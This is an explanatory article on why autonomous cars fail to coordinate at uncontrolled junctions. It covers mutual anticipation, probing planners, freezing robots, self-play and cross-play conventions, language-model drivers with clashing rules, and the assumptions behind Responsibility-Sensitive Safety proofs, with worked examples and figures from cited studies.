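| What the cars conclude | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both think A leads | 53% |
| Both think B leads | 8% |
| Each thinks it leads | 20% |
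| Each thinks it follows | 20% |

*Percentages are rounded.*

When one car leads by 1.5 metres, the chance that both cars estimate that they are ahead drops to about 0.1%. The problem is therefore limited to near ties, which is where the rule is most needed.

Even with perfect measurements, four cars that arrive together can get stuck, each yielding to the car on its right. Li and colleagues have the cars break such deadlocks by probing. Each stopped car moves forward slightly with some probability, provided this wouldn't cause a collision if the others stayed still. In a test with eight cars arriving together, one car probed, the others treated it as the leader, and all eight crossed in turn.

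Li and colleagues tested the method 100 times for each combination of junction type and number of cars. They saw no collisions or deadlocks with two or four cars at three-way and four-way junctions. With six cars at a four-way junction, 3% of runs failed, compared with almost half under an earlier method in which cars chose only between stopping and going. In the hardest case, ten cars at a five-way junction, 84% of runs succeeded.

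Most of the remaining collisions happened when two or more cars probed at once, although each movement would have been safe if the other cars had stayed still. A lower probing probability makes this rarer but lengthens the wait. If four cars each probe with probability 25% at every step, the first movement comes after about 1.5 steps on average, and 38% of the time it involves more than one car. At 5%, the average wait is 5.4 steps, and the first movement involves more than one car 8% of the time. Simultaneous probes don't always end in a crash, but the trade-off resembles the one in the game of Chicken.

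### Different solutions to the same game

Planners based on trajectory games don't need fixed roles. Each planner computes an equilibrium of complete trajectories, one for each car, and then follows its own car's trajectory, assuming the other cars will follow theirs.

The two-car example has two such solutions, one for each car going first. The car that goes first accelerates, and the other holds its speed. If each car computes the solution in which it goes first, both accelerate and collide as before. If each computes the solution in which the other goes first, both hold their speed and collide after 6.00 seconds.

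Lin lists convergence to different equilibria as one cause of failed coordination. Small details of the software could cause this. Many numerical methods start from a guess and improve it until it stops changing, so the guess can determine which equilibrium they find. Two cars would probably agree if they started from the same guess and numbered the vehicles by compass direction, but they might not if each car listed itself first.

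A car could instead try to infer which equilibrium the others expect. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020), Lasse Peters and colleagues simulated a robot that watched people's movements, inferred which equilibrium they were heading for, and adopted it. The robot's predictions improved, and so did the outcomes for everyone. But the method relies on the people having settled on an equilibrium. If two cars both plan to go first and then both adjust to the other, they could both end up waiting.

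Forecasting each vehicle separately causes a related problem. Suppose a third car is waiting to turn left across the paths of A and B, and its predictor gives each of them a 50% chance of going in the next few seconds. If its planner treats these forecasts as independent, it will calculate a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that neither does. But nearly always, one will go while the other waits. Half of the forecast's probability is on outcomes that rarely happen, and the third car may wait for a gap that won't come.

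The original example had the same fault, because the two cars' forecasts could both come true only in a crash.

Joint prediction can rule out such combinations, so the third car would expect either A or B to go. It helps A and B themselves less, because each car computes its own joint forecast. A's forecast may have A going first while B's has B going first, even though each forecast is consistent on its own.

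### Planning for the worst

A planner could avoid relying on any guess about the other car by preparing for everything it might do, but then its own car usually hardly moves. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem. In a dense enough crowd, a robot's planner rates every way forward as unsafe and stops, even though people walk through such crowds all the time.

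Trautman and Krause argued that better forecasts wouldn't fix this, because a dense crowd may contain no gap wide enough for the robot even if it knows exactly where everyone would otherwise walk. People get through such a crowd because they make room for one another, and a robot that leaves this out of its model will find no path.

Two cars are enough to produce the same effect. Suppose a robust planner, which plans for the worst case, assumes the other car could accelerate at up to 3 m/s² at any moment. Both cars have stopped one metre short of the conflict zone. To clear it, a car must travel 9.5 metres, which takes 2.5 seconds at 3 m/s², but the other car could enter after 0.8 seconds. A car using this planner therefore never goes while the other is waiting, and if both use it, neither ever moves.

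*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) measures how this caution affects how often a car goes first, by comparing planners that model the other driver in increasing detail. The robust planner assumes the worst. A "reactive" planner considers several possible futures and includes the other driver's likely response to its own movements. The most advanced planner also probes by moving in a way that makes the other driver reveal whether they will yield. At a crossing without signals, the robust planner went first in 2.6% of runs, the reactive one in 23.9% and the probing one in 48.5%.

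None of the planners had a collision in 600 trials each on a motorway slip road. The robust planner kept the greatest distance but took an average of 5.85 seconds to merge, compared with 4.65 for the probing planner. It also braked and accelerated the hardest, which made the ride less comfortable.

Making a car slightly less cautious can make things worse. Tian and colleagues also tested a simple car that tries to keep its distance from any conflicting vehicle within a set radius. With a radius of 6 to 7.5 metres, it did well among cautious drivers, who gave way to it, and badly among aggressive ones. Between 7.5 and 11 metres, it did worst with every kind of traffic, because it was too cautious to make others yield but not cautious enough to stay out of their way. Between 11.5 and 13 metres, it did well everywhere, and above 13 metres it got stuck.

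Stopping can cause a crash if other cars don't predict it. In one simulation run, with a 14-metre radius, a car stopped inside a roundabout for a vehicle on its right that was still some distance away. The car on its left had predicted that it would keep moving, and drove into it.

### When both cars probe

The probing planner's 48.5% result came only from tests against scripted drivers. Outside a set distance, a scripted driver aims for its preferred speed. Within that distance, a cautious driver aims to go slower than the approaching car, and an aggressive one aims to go faster. The planner's model includes both types and initially assigns each a 50% probability. In one merging run, the planner accelerated briefly after 0.6 seconds, detected that the other driver was yielding, and moved into the gap.

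Half the scripted drivers in the merging trials were cautious. If the crossing trials used the same mix, a car that went ahead of every cautious driver and yielded to every aggressive one would go first 50% of the time. The probing planner therefore seems to identify cautious drivers very well. But only one car can go first, so some of the planner's advantage comes from making the other car wait.

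Suppose both cars run it. Both accelerate briefly as a test, so each sees the other speed up on approach, as an aggressive driver would. If that observation is seven times as likely from an aggressive driver as from a cautious one, each car's belief that the other is aggressive rises from 50% to 88%. A second such observation raises it to 98%. Both cars then yield, so each sees the other behave like a cautious driver. After four observations of this behavior, the belief falls to 2%, and both cars go again.

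Each car draws a confident but wrong conclusion from the evidence because its planner's list of possible drivers leaves out a car running the same test. Adding that type would help only if the planner also had a rule for what to do next. A difference in timing would help more, because if one car probes half a second before the other, the second classifies the first as an aggressive driver and gives way before starting its own test.

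The comparison by Qi and colleagues includes no published run with two probing planners, so this sequence is deduced from the planner's rules. The closest direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose cars probed at random from a standstill and collided mostly when two or more moved at once.

### Would the cars notice in time?

A strong objection to all these examples is that cars replan several times a second, so each would see the other speeding up long before they met. A collision that depends on both cars keeping to a bad plan for 4.49 seconds is unrealistic.

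The two-car example can test this. Let both cars replan every quarter of a second, and let each forecast that the other will hold its latest speed. Each then calculates the acceleration it needs to be clear one second before the other arrives. When both are *d* metres from the zone and travelling at *v* m/s:

Required acceleration = 2(*v* + 8.5) ÷ (*d*/*v* − 1)²

The 8.5 metres are the length of the zone plus the length of the car.

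| Time | Speed of both cars | Distance to the zone | Acceleration each now needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | 10.0 m/s | 60.0 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 0.25 s | 10.4 m/s | 57.5 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 0.50 s | 10.8 m/s | 54.8 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| 0.75 s | 11.4 m/s | 52.0 m | 3.1 m/s² |
| 1.00 s | 12.2 m/s | 49.1 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| 1.25 s | 13.3 m/s | 45.9 m | 7.3 m/s² |

Every time one car accelerates, the other has to accelerate harder to stay ahead of it. By 1.25 seconds, the required acceleration is more than most cars can manage. The cars are then still 46 metres from the zone and could stop in about 22 metres, allowing half a second to react and then braking at 6 m/s². The objection is therefore correct that the cars would notice in time, but what they do next depends on their limits.

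Suppose both planners limit acceleration to 3 m/s². Both reach that limit at 0.75 seconds and switch to letting the other car go first. Each forecasts when the other will leave the zone and slows to arrive one second later. But the other car is slowing too, so the forecast departure gets later at every replan. If they keep following this rule, they reach the edge of the zone together after about 8.5 seconds, at roughly 2 m/s. A safety layer can easily stop them at that speed, and the result is a standoff.

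If one planner's acceleration limit is 2 m/s² and the other's is 3 m/s², the car with the lower limit stops trying to go first at 0.5 seconds and begins to slow. At the next two replans, the acceleration the other car needs falls from 2.3 to 2.1 and then to 1.8 m/s², so it continues and passes first. Replanning works here because the two cars respond differently to the same situation. Cars that replan at different moments may benefit in a similar way, since one starts slowing before the other has decided what to do.

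A small head start doesn't have this effect. If one car begins 30 cm closer, the two required accelerations differ by only about 0.05 m/s², and both cars still pass the 3 m/s² limit at the same replan. The car behind also accelerates slightly harder, which reduces the other's lead.

Both cars can keep accelerating until it is too late, but only if their planners are less careful. Suppose each car plans to be clear just as the other arrives. The required acceleration is then 17*v*²/*d*², which starts at only 0.5 m/s² and grows slowly. With very frequent replanning, both cars are travelling at 12.6 m/s and accelerating at 2.5 m/s² when they are 33 metres away.

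At this distance, braking at 3 m/s² would only just stop the cars. Autoware's intersection module stops checking for collisions once only sharp braking would work. If these cars' planners do the same, the cars will keep going. At the same acceleration, they would enter the zone 2.2 seconds later at 18 m/s. Emergency braking could prevent this if it began within about two-thirds of a second. A safety layer that required one second between the cars' arrival times would have stopped them much earlier.

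Replanning mostly turns collisions into standoffs. Cars that replan from 60 metres out with a clear view collide only if several safeguards are missing, whereas a standoff requires only two similar planners.

### Updating the forecast without updating the model

The cars simulated by Tian and colleagues also replanned every quarter of a second, and they still collided and got stuck. Each replan used the latest positions and speeds but kept the same assumption about how the other cars reason. A level-2 car that saw another level-2 car coming would still predict that the other car was about to yield.

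Tian and colleagues also built an adaptive car that watches other cars and revises its estimate of their level. It was much less sensitive to the kind of traffic around it, and its success rate at a single junction was close to the best of any fixed level. It still had some collisions and deadlocks, more of them in dense traffic. In one run, the adaptive car and a cautious car yielded to each other at a roundabout, and the adaptive car eventually went too late to finish within the 300-second limit. The researchers suggest that it should give more weight to its latest observations.

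That could backfire when two adaptive cars meet, a case these tests did not include. Suppose both cars follow the published updating rule and start with a 50% belief that the other is level 2. Under the rule, 50% is enough to count the other car as aggressive, so both yield. After seeing the other yield, each car lowers its belief to 38%, and both go. Each then raises its belief to 55% and yields again, after which the belief drops to 41%. The cars would switch between starting and braking every quarter of a second. Giving new evidence more weight would make the swings in belief larger.

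An adaptive car can also misjudge another car from behavior it has observed correctly. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, an adaptive car detected a second car yielding to a third, as the priority rules required. It inferred that the second car was cautious and crossed ahead of it, although the second car had priority. The second car waited, so nothing went wrong, but a more assertive car might not have waited.

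Better models of other drivers also take longer to run. In the comparison by Qi and colleagues, the probing planner took an average of 1.15 seconds per plan on a laptop, while the simulation moved forward in steps of 0.05 seconds. The robust planner took 0.047 seconds. A car that took over a second to plan would lose much of the protection that replanning gives. The researchers therefore switch between planners, using the probing one only when needed, which was 1.4% of the time in their merging trials. Switching reduced the average planning time to 0.31 seconds.

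*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026) describes a five-car simulation in which decisions are also slow. Each car started at 20 m/s, up to 75 metres from the crossing. Three cars had learned to drive by trial and error, and the other two held their speed whatever happened. Once a second, each learned car had to raise or lower its target speed by 5 m/s and could not keep it the same. At the starting speed, a car covers 20 metres between decisions.

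Test runs of two existing learning methods ended in a collision 35 and 31 times out of 100. The researchers' method adds a central coordinator, which sees all five cars and sends a signal of four numbers to those with learned driving policies. It had no collisions in 100 runs, and its cars crossed in 7.8 steps on average, compared with 12.7 and 13.2 for the other two methods.

Collision rates above 30% are weak evidence of how often cars would crash on real streets. Lifshits and colleagues designed the scenarios so that simple yielding would not resolve them, and trained every method for only 900 runs. The cars also learned responses to traffic without necessarily forecasting what the others would do, so some of the crashes may have come from poor driving rather than mutual anticipation.

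The coordinator's perfect score also warrants some caution, because the same design had a success rate of 80% when the researchers trained it in one phase instead of gradually adding cars. Cars that use the coordinator receive information about other vehicles only through its signal. When the researchers replaced that signal with zeros, the average score fell from 56.6 to −304.7, close to the penalty for a single collision.

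## Simulations of whole traffic streams and of cars that learn to drive together

On a busy road, cars arrive seconds apart, so whether a waiting car ever gets to cross depends on the spacing of the whole stream. Safarov, Kent and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Emergent Crossing Regimes of Identical Autonomous Vehicles at an Uncontrolled Intersection*. They used a deliberately simple setup of two ring roads that cross once, with 30 identical cars on each.

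Away from the junction, every car follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, preferred speed and distance to the car in front. The preferred speed is 13 m/s and the following gap is 1.6 seconds. Near the junction, a car checks whether it has time to cross ahead of the next car on the other road, or else behind it. If it can do neither, it stops. The check includes a two-second buffer in front of each vehicle, which guarantees that no two cars collide.

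The researchers varied the density of traffic by changing the length of the rings, and simulated an hour at each density. Up to about 0.015 cars per metre on each road, or one car every 67 m, cars from the two roads took turns without slowing down. Above 0.02 cars per metre, or one every 50 m, one road's cars flowed through without a break while the other road's cars stood in a queue. Small differences in the starting positions determined which road's cars kept moving. At densities in between, one stream dominated for a while, but its spacing was uneven enough to let an occasional car out of the queue.

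### Why the same safe rule gives both results

To clear the conflict zone, a car has to cover the 4 m width of the road plus its own 4.4 m length. At the limit of turn-taking, the cars travel at about 12.6 m/s, so this takes 0.67 seconds. Between two cars on one road, there has to be time for one of them to clear the zone, for one car from the other road to do the same, and for a buffer before each:

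Time needed = 2 × (8.4 ÷ 12.6 + 2) = 5.3 s

Distance between cars = 5.3 × 12.6 ≈ 67 m

With cars 50 m apart, the IDM formula gives a speed of about 12.2 m/s, so a car arrives roughly every 4.1 seconds. Cars can follow each other comfortably at that spacing, but nobody has time to cross between them, and the formula includes no way for the queue to create a gap long enough to cross.

A car that has already stopped needs an even longer gap. Accelerating from rest at 1.5 m/s², it takes 3.3 seconds to cover the 8.4 m, so it needs about 8 seconds between cars on the other road. Gaps that long exist only when there are fewer than about 0.010 cars per metre. At densities between 0.010 and 0.015 cars per metre, the same traffic could probably either take turns smoothly or leave one road stuck.

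Safarov and colleagues started every run with the cars evenly spaced and one road shifted by half a gap, so that cars from the two roads would alternate. At low density, the junction rule was never needed. These runs show that turn-taking can last, but they are weak evidence that it would develop among cars arriving at random.

Capture also reduces the number of cars that get through the junction. At the highest density at which cars still take turns, the two roads together carry about 1,350 cars an hour. At 0.02 cars per metre, a captured junction carries only about 880, although both roads have more cars on them. Halving the buffer to one second would raise the limit for turn-taking to roughly 0.025 cars per metre, but capture would still occur above that density, and the shorter buffer would leave less room for error.

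The ring roads probably exaggerate how long capture lasts. The same 30 cars keep circling, so the traffic never thins out, whereas on a real road a traffic light further up would regularly leave gaps. A human driver might also stop to let someone in. But Safarov and colleagues concluded that a fixed rule that prevents collisions and also works well at every level of traffic is extremely hard to design. They suggested changing the cars' rules or adding a central controller for busy periods.

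### Road rules that cars learn for themselves

Engineers could instead let cars learn to share a junction. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) trained simulated cars this way without teaching them any traffic rules. A car earned a reward for reaching its destination and lost as much for hitting another car or leaving the road. Smaller penalties discouraged jerky driving and slow progress.

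The cars came to follow something like road rules, obeying the traffic light more often as traffic grew denser or their sensors got worse. A car alone at a junction gains nothing by obeying a light, and one that sees well may be able to cross safely on red. The researchers degraded the simulated lidar by deleting a share of its readings at random.

Lanes developed under similar conditions. With few cars, the traffic circled the middle of the junction as if it were a roundabout, but with eight it settled into two lanes on the right-hand side. Cars kept to their lanes more consistently when 25% or 50% of lidar readings were missing, but at 75% the training no longer worked well.

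At a junction copied from a real map, the cars also learned to let whichever car arrived first leave first, though nobody had taught them this rule. They followed it about 85% of the time, so a car that relied on it would be wrong about one time in seven.

The rules that cars learn for traffic lights can also be arbitrary. Each car received the state of the light as one of three numbers, with no hint of which meant stop. After each training run, Pal and colleagues had to watch the cars to work out which number they were treating as red. Cars from different runs could therefore respond to the same light in opposite ways. All the cars in each experiment shared one policy, so cars from different runs never met on the same road.

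Cars can also learn to drive aggressively. In *Social Learning for Sequential Driving Dilemmas* (2023), researchers at Columbia University trained cars to cross a simple grid by choosing "go" or "stop", with partners drawn at random from a pool. Each car learned a cooperative policy, which gave more weight to avoiding a crash, and a selfish one, which gave more weight to its own travel time. They then ran every combination of the two policies 1,000 times for each pair of cars.

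At the junction, some pairs of cars were in a prisoner's dilemma. Each car did better with its selfish policy whatever the other did, although both would have done better if both had cooperated. Cars on a two-lane highway, which earned a reward for forming a platoon, faced no such dilemma.

This conflicts with Chicken, in which the best reply to a car that goes is to wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two selfish cars must lose less, on average, than a car that yields to a selfish one. That is possible only if the selfish cars rarely crashed or lost little reward when they did. The study is therefore better evidence that a badly chosen reward can teach cars to push in than that pushing in benefits them at a real crossing.

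### Self-play at scale

Later projects trained cars on far more traffic. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that Apple researchers trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in under ten days. They used self-play, in which copies of the policy also control everyone else on the road, so the traffic improves as the policy does.

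In the simulator Gigaflow, a single neural network drives all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, up to 150 at a time. Each gets its own random mix of rewards for progress, safety and obeying the law, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights and a rare few drive against the traffic. When the network drives a car, it receives only that car's mix, so it has to learn to cope with drivers it can't predict.

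With enough training, these cars overcame problems similar to junction capture. In a test where several motorway lanes narrowed to one, partly trained cars in the leftmost lane usually failed to merge. After 20 times as much training, cars from every lane got through. Fully trained cars from three streams also merged at a road closure without traffic lights.

In a longer test, the cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. The researchers compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. But every car in the test ran the same policy, with settings that put safety first, so the result mainly measures how well the policy drives among copies of itself.

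Cars that drive well together may be following rules no human driver would expect. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a similar but smaller policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They then set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line would collide if both kept a constant speed.

There were no collisions in 63 tests, although a true collision rate of up to about 5% could plausibly produce that result. In 59% of the encounters, the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, whereas a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the give-way lines from the cars changed who yielded in only one case. The researchers had not penalised cars for crossing these lines, so the training did not directly teach them what the lines meant.

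Sisask and colleagues also tested the policy among scripted vehicles in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In some runs, the car pulled out to overtake, an oncoming vehicle braked, and the two ended in a standoff, with neither making way. The researchers say the policy probably scored lower than Gigaflow partly because it relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

In their training data, each car also had a random penalty for crashing, between 0 and 1. Cars with a penalty below 0.1 would appear in 19% of random pairs, but they were involved in 49% of the collisions. The other car's penalty made little difference, so raising one car's penalty gave it only limited protection from a car with a low penalty.

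### Pairing cars that trained apart

Habits learned in one population can fail in another, and how badly depends on how much the two differ. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains that self-play often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together. Researchers test for this with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

The mildest mismatch is between cars trained by the same method from different random starting values. In the simulations for *Nocturne* (2022), half the cars in a scene came from one training run and half from another. The researchers tried every pairing of five runs on 100 recorded scenes and found no sign of a coordination problem. But the cars often failed in scenes that required interaction, whichever run the other cars came from. The researchers warn that incompatible conventions might appear once cars become more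 capable.

The danger is clearer when the cars' driving policies differ more. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies by self-play and tested them in 1,000 difficult scenes. The cars caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but about ten times as many among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Training for up to 100 billion steps did not eliminate this difference.

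The policies collided most often when the cars around them replayed recordings of human drivers, which can't react. IDM cars respond mainly to the vehicle in front, so they may not make room for one coming from the side. The pattern suggests that the policies had learned to rely on others making room, as copies of themselves would.

Gigaflow's cars did better among unfamiliar traffic. They had 187 collisions in one set of 44,097 scenes where IDM controlled the other vehicles. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the cars' performance to the random driving styles in Gigaflow's training, which prepare a car for more than one kind of driver.

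A small amount of human data seems to help too. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained cars by self-play while penalising them for straying too far from a model of human driving. They tested the cars on 10,000 recorded scenes, first among replayed human traffic and then with every car running the same policy.

| Training | All collisions, replayed humans | Collisions the car caused, replayed humans | All collisions, copies of itself |
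|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play, 30 minutes of human data | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Self-play, 3 hours of human data | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Imitating humans, 52 days of data | 4.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% |

*Share of test scenes, from Cornelisse and colleagues.*

Some of the improvement comes from slower driving rather than from shared conventions. Cars trained with human data took 6.4 seconds on average to finish their short trips, compared with 3.8 for cars trained only by self-play. In the 200 hardest scenes, even the cars trained with human data caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time.

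The last row should concern companies that train cars mainly on human driving, because the imitating cars crashed more often among copies of themselves than among replayed humans. They also left the road in more than half of the tests with copies, so poor driving explains at least some of the extra crashes.

A cleaner comparison comes from cars that Cornelisse and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning directly among replayed humans. These cars caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with that traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% when every car ran the learned policy. Replayed humans never adjust to the car being trained, so it learns little about how to handle other cars that do.

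### Language models with different national rules

The experiment by Hammond and colleagues comes closest to a direct clash of conventions. It used two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, one tuned to American rules for emergency vehicles and the other to Indian rules. Each model chose manoeuvres for one of two cars on a two-lane road as an ambulance approached from behind. In most runs, the cars' conflicting moves blocked the ambulance, which the researchers counted as a failure.

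Untuned models rarely failed, but this doesn't rule out that tuning made the models worse at coordinating in general. Testing a pair tuned to the same country's rule would have shown whether it did. Still, most of the failures probably happened because the cars moved to opposite sides.

Newer models can still clash even when no one gives them different rules. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two players must cross a bridge in single file. GPT 5.2's strategy was to stay off the bridge while the other player was on it, and to back off at random if both entered at once. Grok 4.1 Fast also worked out a way to decide who goes first, but the two models' strategies were incompatible.

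### Perception, braking and software

Most of these simulations give cars a much better view than they would have on a street. Sisask and colleagues assume perfect observation, with nothing hidden behind walls. Gigaflow adds some noise and hides some vehicles, but its cars mostly don't have to recognise objects from sensor data. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) goes further by training cars on simulated images.

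Poor perception could change the policy that cars learn, as well as cause mistakes in following it. The cars that Pal and colleagues trained learned different habits when their sensors were worse, so a convention learned with perfect vision may not be the one that cars would settle on with real sensors. Two cars may also see different things. If a parked lorry blocks only one car's view of the other, only the other car knows that there is anyone to coordinate with.

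Braking is also idealised. The guarantee against collisions on the ring roads holds only if cars slow as the model expects. Sisask and colleagues varied tyre grip and made cars respond up to 10% more or less strongly to their controls. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, whose cars handle differently. But the lowest friction coefficient they used was 0.7, at which a car travelling at 13 m/s can stop in about 12 m. At 0.3, a plausible value for packed snow, it would need about 29 m.

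These simulations leave out differences in the cars' software, which is their largest omission for studying mutual anticipation. The ring-road cars were identical, and one network drove all of Gigaflow's traffic. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, with different rewards and ways of moving, but doesn't pair one company's planner with another's. Two commercial fleets could differ in their forecasts, safety margins and priority rules all at once.

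Such differences wouldn't always make things worse. On the ring roads, a single car that kept eight seconds behind the one in front would let a car out of the queue on each lap.

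## What proofs about single-car safety rules guarantee, and what they leave out

A mathematical proof can cover every combination of companies' planners, including planners that nobody has written yet, provided that every car obeys a stated rule. No set of simulations can do this. Test driving is also a slow way to establish safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculate that a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles to show a rate of one death per billion hours, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. The company would have to start again after any change to its planning software.

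Three researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in a paper. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a collision, and that no collisions happen if every road user follows the rules. It doesn't guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, since the only sure way to avoid every dangerous situation is to stay parked. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car steers into it.

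### Keeping a safe distance

RSS starts with two cars in one lane. The rear car must leave enough room to stop even if the car in front brakes hard without warning. The smallest safe distance is:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*

- *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
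- *b* is the braking that the rear car must at least achieve afterwards.
- *B* is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, on the pessimistic assumption that it is accelerating. The third term is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car extra room. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

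Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, the response time is half a second, *a* is 1.5 m/s², *b* is 6 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The rear car then needs a gap of 5.0 + 0.2 + 9.6 − 6.3, or about 8.6 m. If it allowed for the front car stopping instantly, it would need 14.8 m.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below the safe distance, and it then requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time, then must brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car must not start moving while the situation is dangerous. The front car must never brake harder than *B*.

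The proof is by induction over time, starting from a moment when the gap is safe. A collision can only happen after the gap becomes unsafe. At the instant the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car still has exactly the room the formula requires, so the proper response either restores a safe gap or stops the car in time. In both cases, the car next drives from a safe position, and the same argument applies again.

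The proof works for a car with many neighbours because nearly every duty is a limit on acceleration, so the car can work out one limit for each neighbour and obey the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would fail if RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, because it might have to brake for the car in front at the same moment.

### Crossing paths and right of way

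At a junction, neither car is simply behind the other. RSS treats two cars on crossing routes as safely apart if one of three conditions holds, and the condition that held last determines who must brake when it fails:

- Any car without priority can still stop before it reaches the other's route. If it is about to lose that ability, it must brake, and the car with priority can drive normally.
- One car is so much closer to the conflict zone that the other could stop behind it, as if they were in the same lane. If the gap becomes too small, the car that is further away must brake.
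- The two cars cannot reach any shared point at the same time, even if both respond late. If this stops being true, both must brake.

With the numbers above, the second condition can help only if one car is at least about 8.6 m closer than the other, so two cars that are both 60 m away depend on the first condition. That condition works well if both planners know that one road has priority, because the car without priority stops and lets the other through. If neither road has priority, the condition applies to both cars, so both must brake and they end up in a standoff. RSS allows one of them to enter while the other stays put, but it has no rule for choosing which.

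RSS also limits priority through the principle that right of way "is given, not taken". A car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to stop. More generally, a car must avoid a collision that would be another driver's fault if it can do so without causing a different one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that no collision can happen if all road users respond properly. They give the inductive proof for parallel lanes and say it extends to crossing routes. This is plausible, since each duty at a crossing is also a duty to brake, but they leave out the steps needed for a full proof for junctions.

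### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee depends on the values chosen for *a*, *b*, *B* and ρ. If a car in front brakes harder than *B*, the proof no longer applies and the car behind may hit it. Setting *B* very high would cover more cases but make cars keep such long gaps that traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose the values, which would define what each driver may assume about other drivers. They also accept that the values should differ on wet or icy roads.

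The proof also assumes that each car knows where the others are and how fast they are moving. The RSS paper handles sensing errors separately, with a statistical argument. RSS lets a driver assume that cars hidden behind buildings are not approaching unreasonably fast. Without some such assumption, no car could pull out of a blind side road.

At a crossing, the cars must agree on who has priority. A map can settle this when one road has a yield sign, but when priority depends on who arrived first, cars that arrive at nearly the same time may still disagree.

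Finally, the guarantee holds only if everyone complies, including drivers who are not part of the encounter. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car behind sees the vehicle too late to stop. The car behind followed the rules but still crashes, because the driver who swerved, who is not in the collision, broke them. In traffic with human drivers, a company can rely on RSS to show that its car was not to blame for a crash, but not to show that the car will avoid every crash.

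### The last moment to brake

Even when planners disagree, a safety layer that watches only its own stopping distance can prevent a collision. In the two-car example, both cars accelerate at 1.5 m/s² from 60 m away and would enter the conflict zone after 4.49 seconds. Suppose that they can brake at 6 m/s² with no delay. A car can still stop short as long as its braking distance is no longer than the distance it has left:

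(10 + 1.5*t*)² ÷ 12 = 60 − 10*t* − 0.75*t*²

*t* = 3.31 s

By then, each car is travelling at 15.0 m/s and is 18.7 m from the zone.

| Both cars start braking at | Distance left | Speed at that moment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.81 s | 26.0 m | 14.2 m/s | Both stop 9.1 m short |
| 3.31 s | 18.7 m | 15.0 m/s | Both stop at the edge |
| 3.50 s | 15.8 m | 15.3 m/s | Both enter at 6.5 m/s |
| 4.00 s | 8.0 m | 16.0 m/s | Both enter at 12.6 m/s |

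*Braking at 6 m/s² with no delay.*

A delay of a fifth of a second after the last safe moment turns a stop into a crash at about 24 km/h. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the layer has to act by 2.81 seconds.

Safety also depends on grip. On snow that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the last safe moment to brake comes at 2.44 seconds. A layer that assumed 6 m/s² would wait until 3.31 seconds, and both cars would slide into the zone at 10.6 m/s.

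A safety layer that acts in time doesn't need to predict the other car's plan or agree with it on who has priority. If only one car has such a layer, that car stops and the other passes in front of it. If both have one, both stop, which prevents the collision but leaves them in a standoff.

### Counting the other car's caution twice

Because one car's braking is enough to prevent a collision, a designer may be tempted to rely on the other car to brake, especially since a safety layer that never relied on other road users could leave its car stuck in traffic. But if each car's layer holds back because the other car can still stop and is obliged to, neither will intervene.

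Until 3.31 seconds, each layer correctly calculates that the other car can stop. But each also assumes that the other car will brake, when neither car brakes or plans to. Both layers make the same error because each car's margin of safety depends entirely on the other car braking.

Waiting to see whether the other car brakes doesn't solve the problem when the cars are evenly matched, because both reach their last chance to stop at the same moment. If each layer waits until 3.31 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds to detect that the other car hasn't braked, both cars brake too late and enter the zone at 8.3 m/s.

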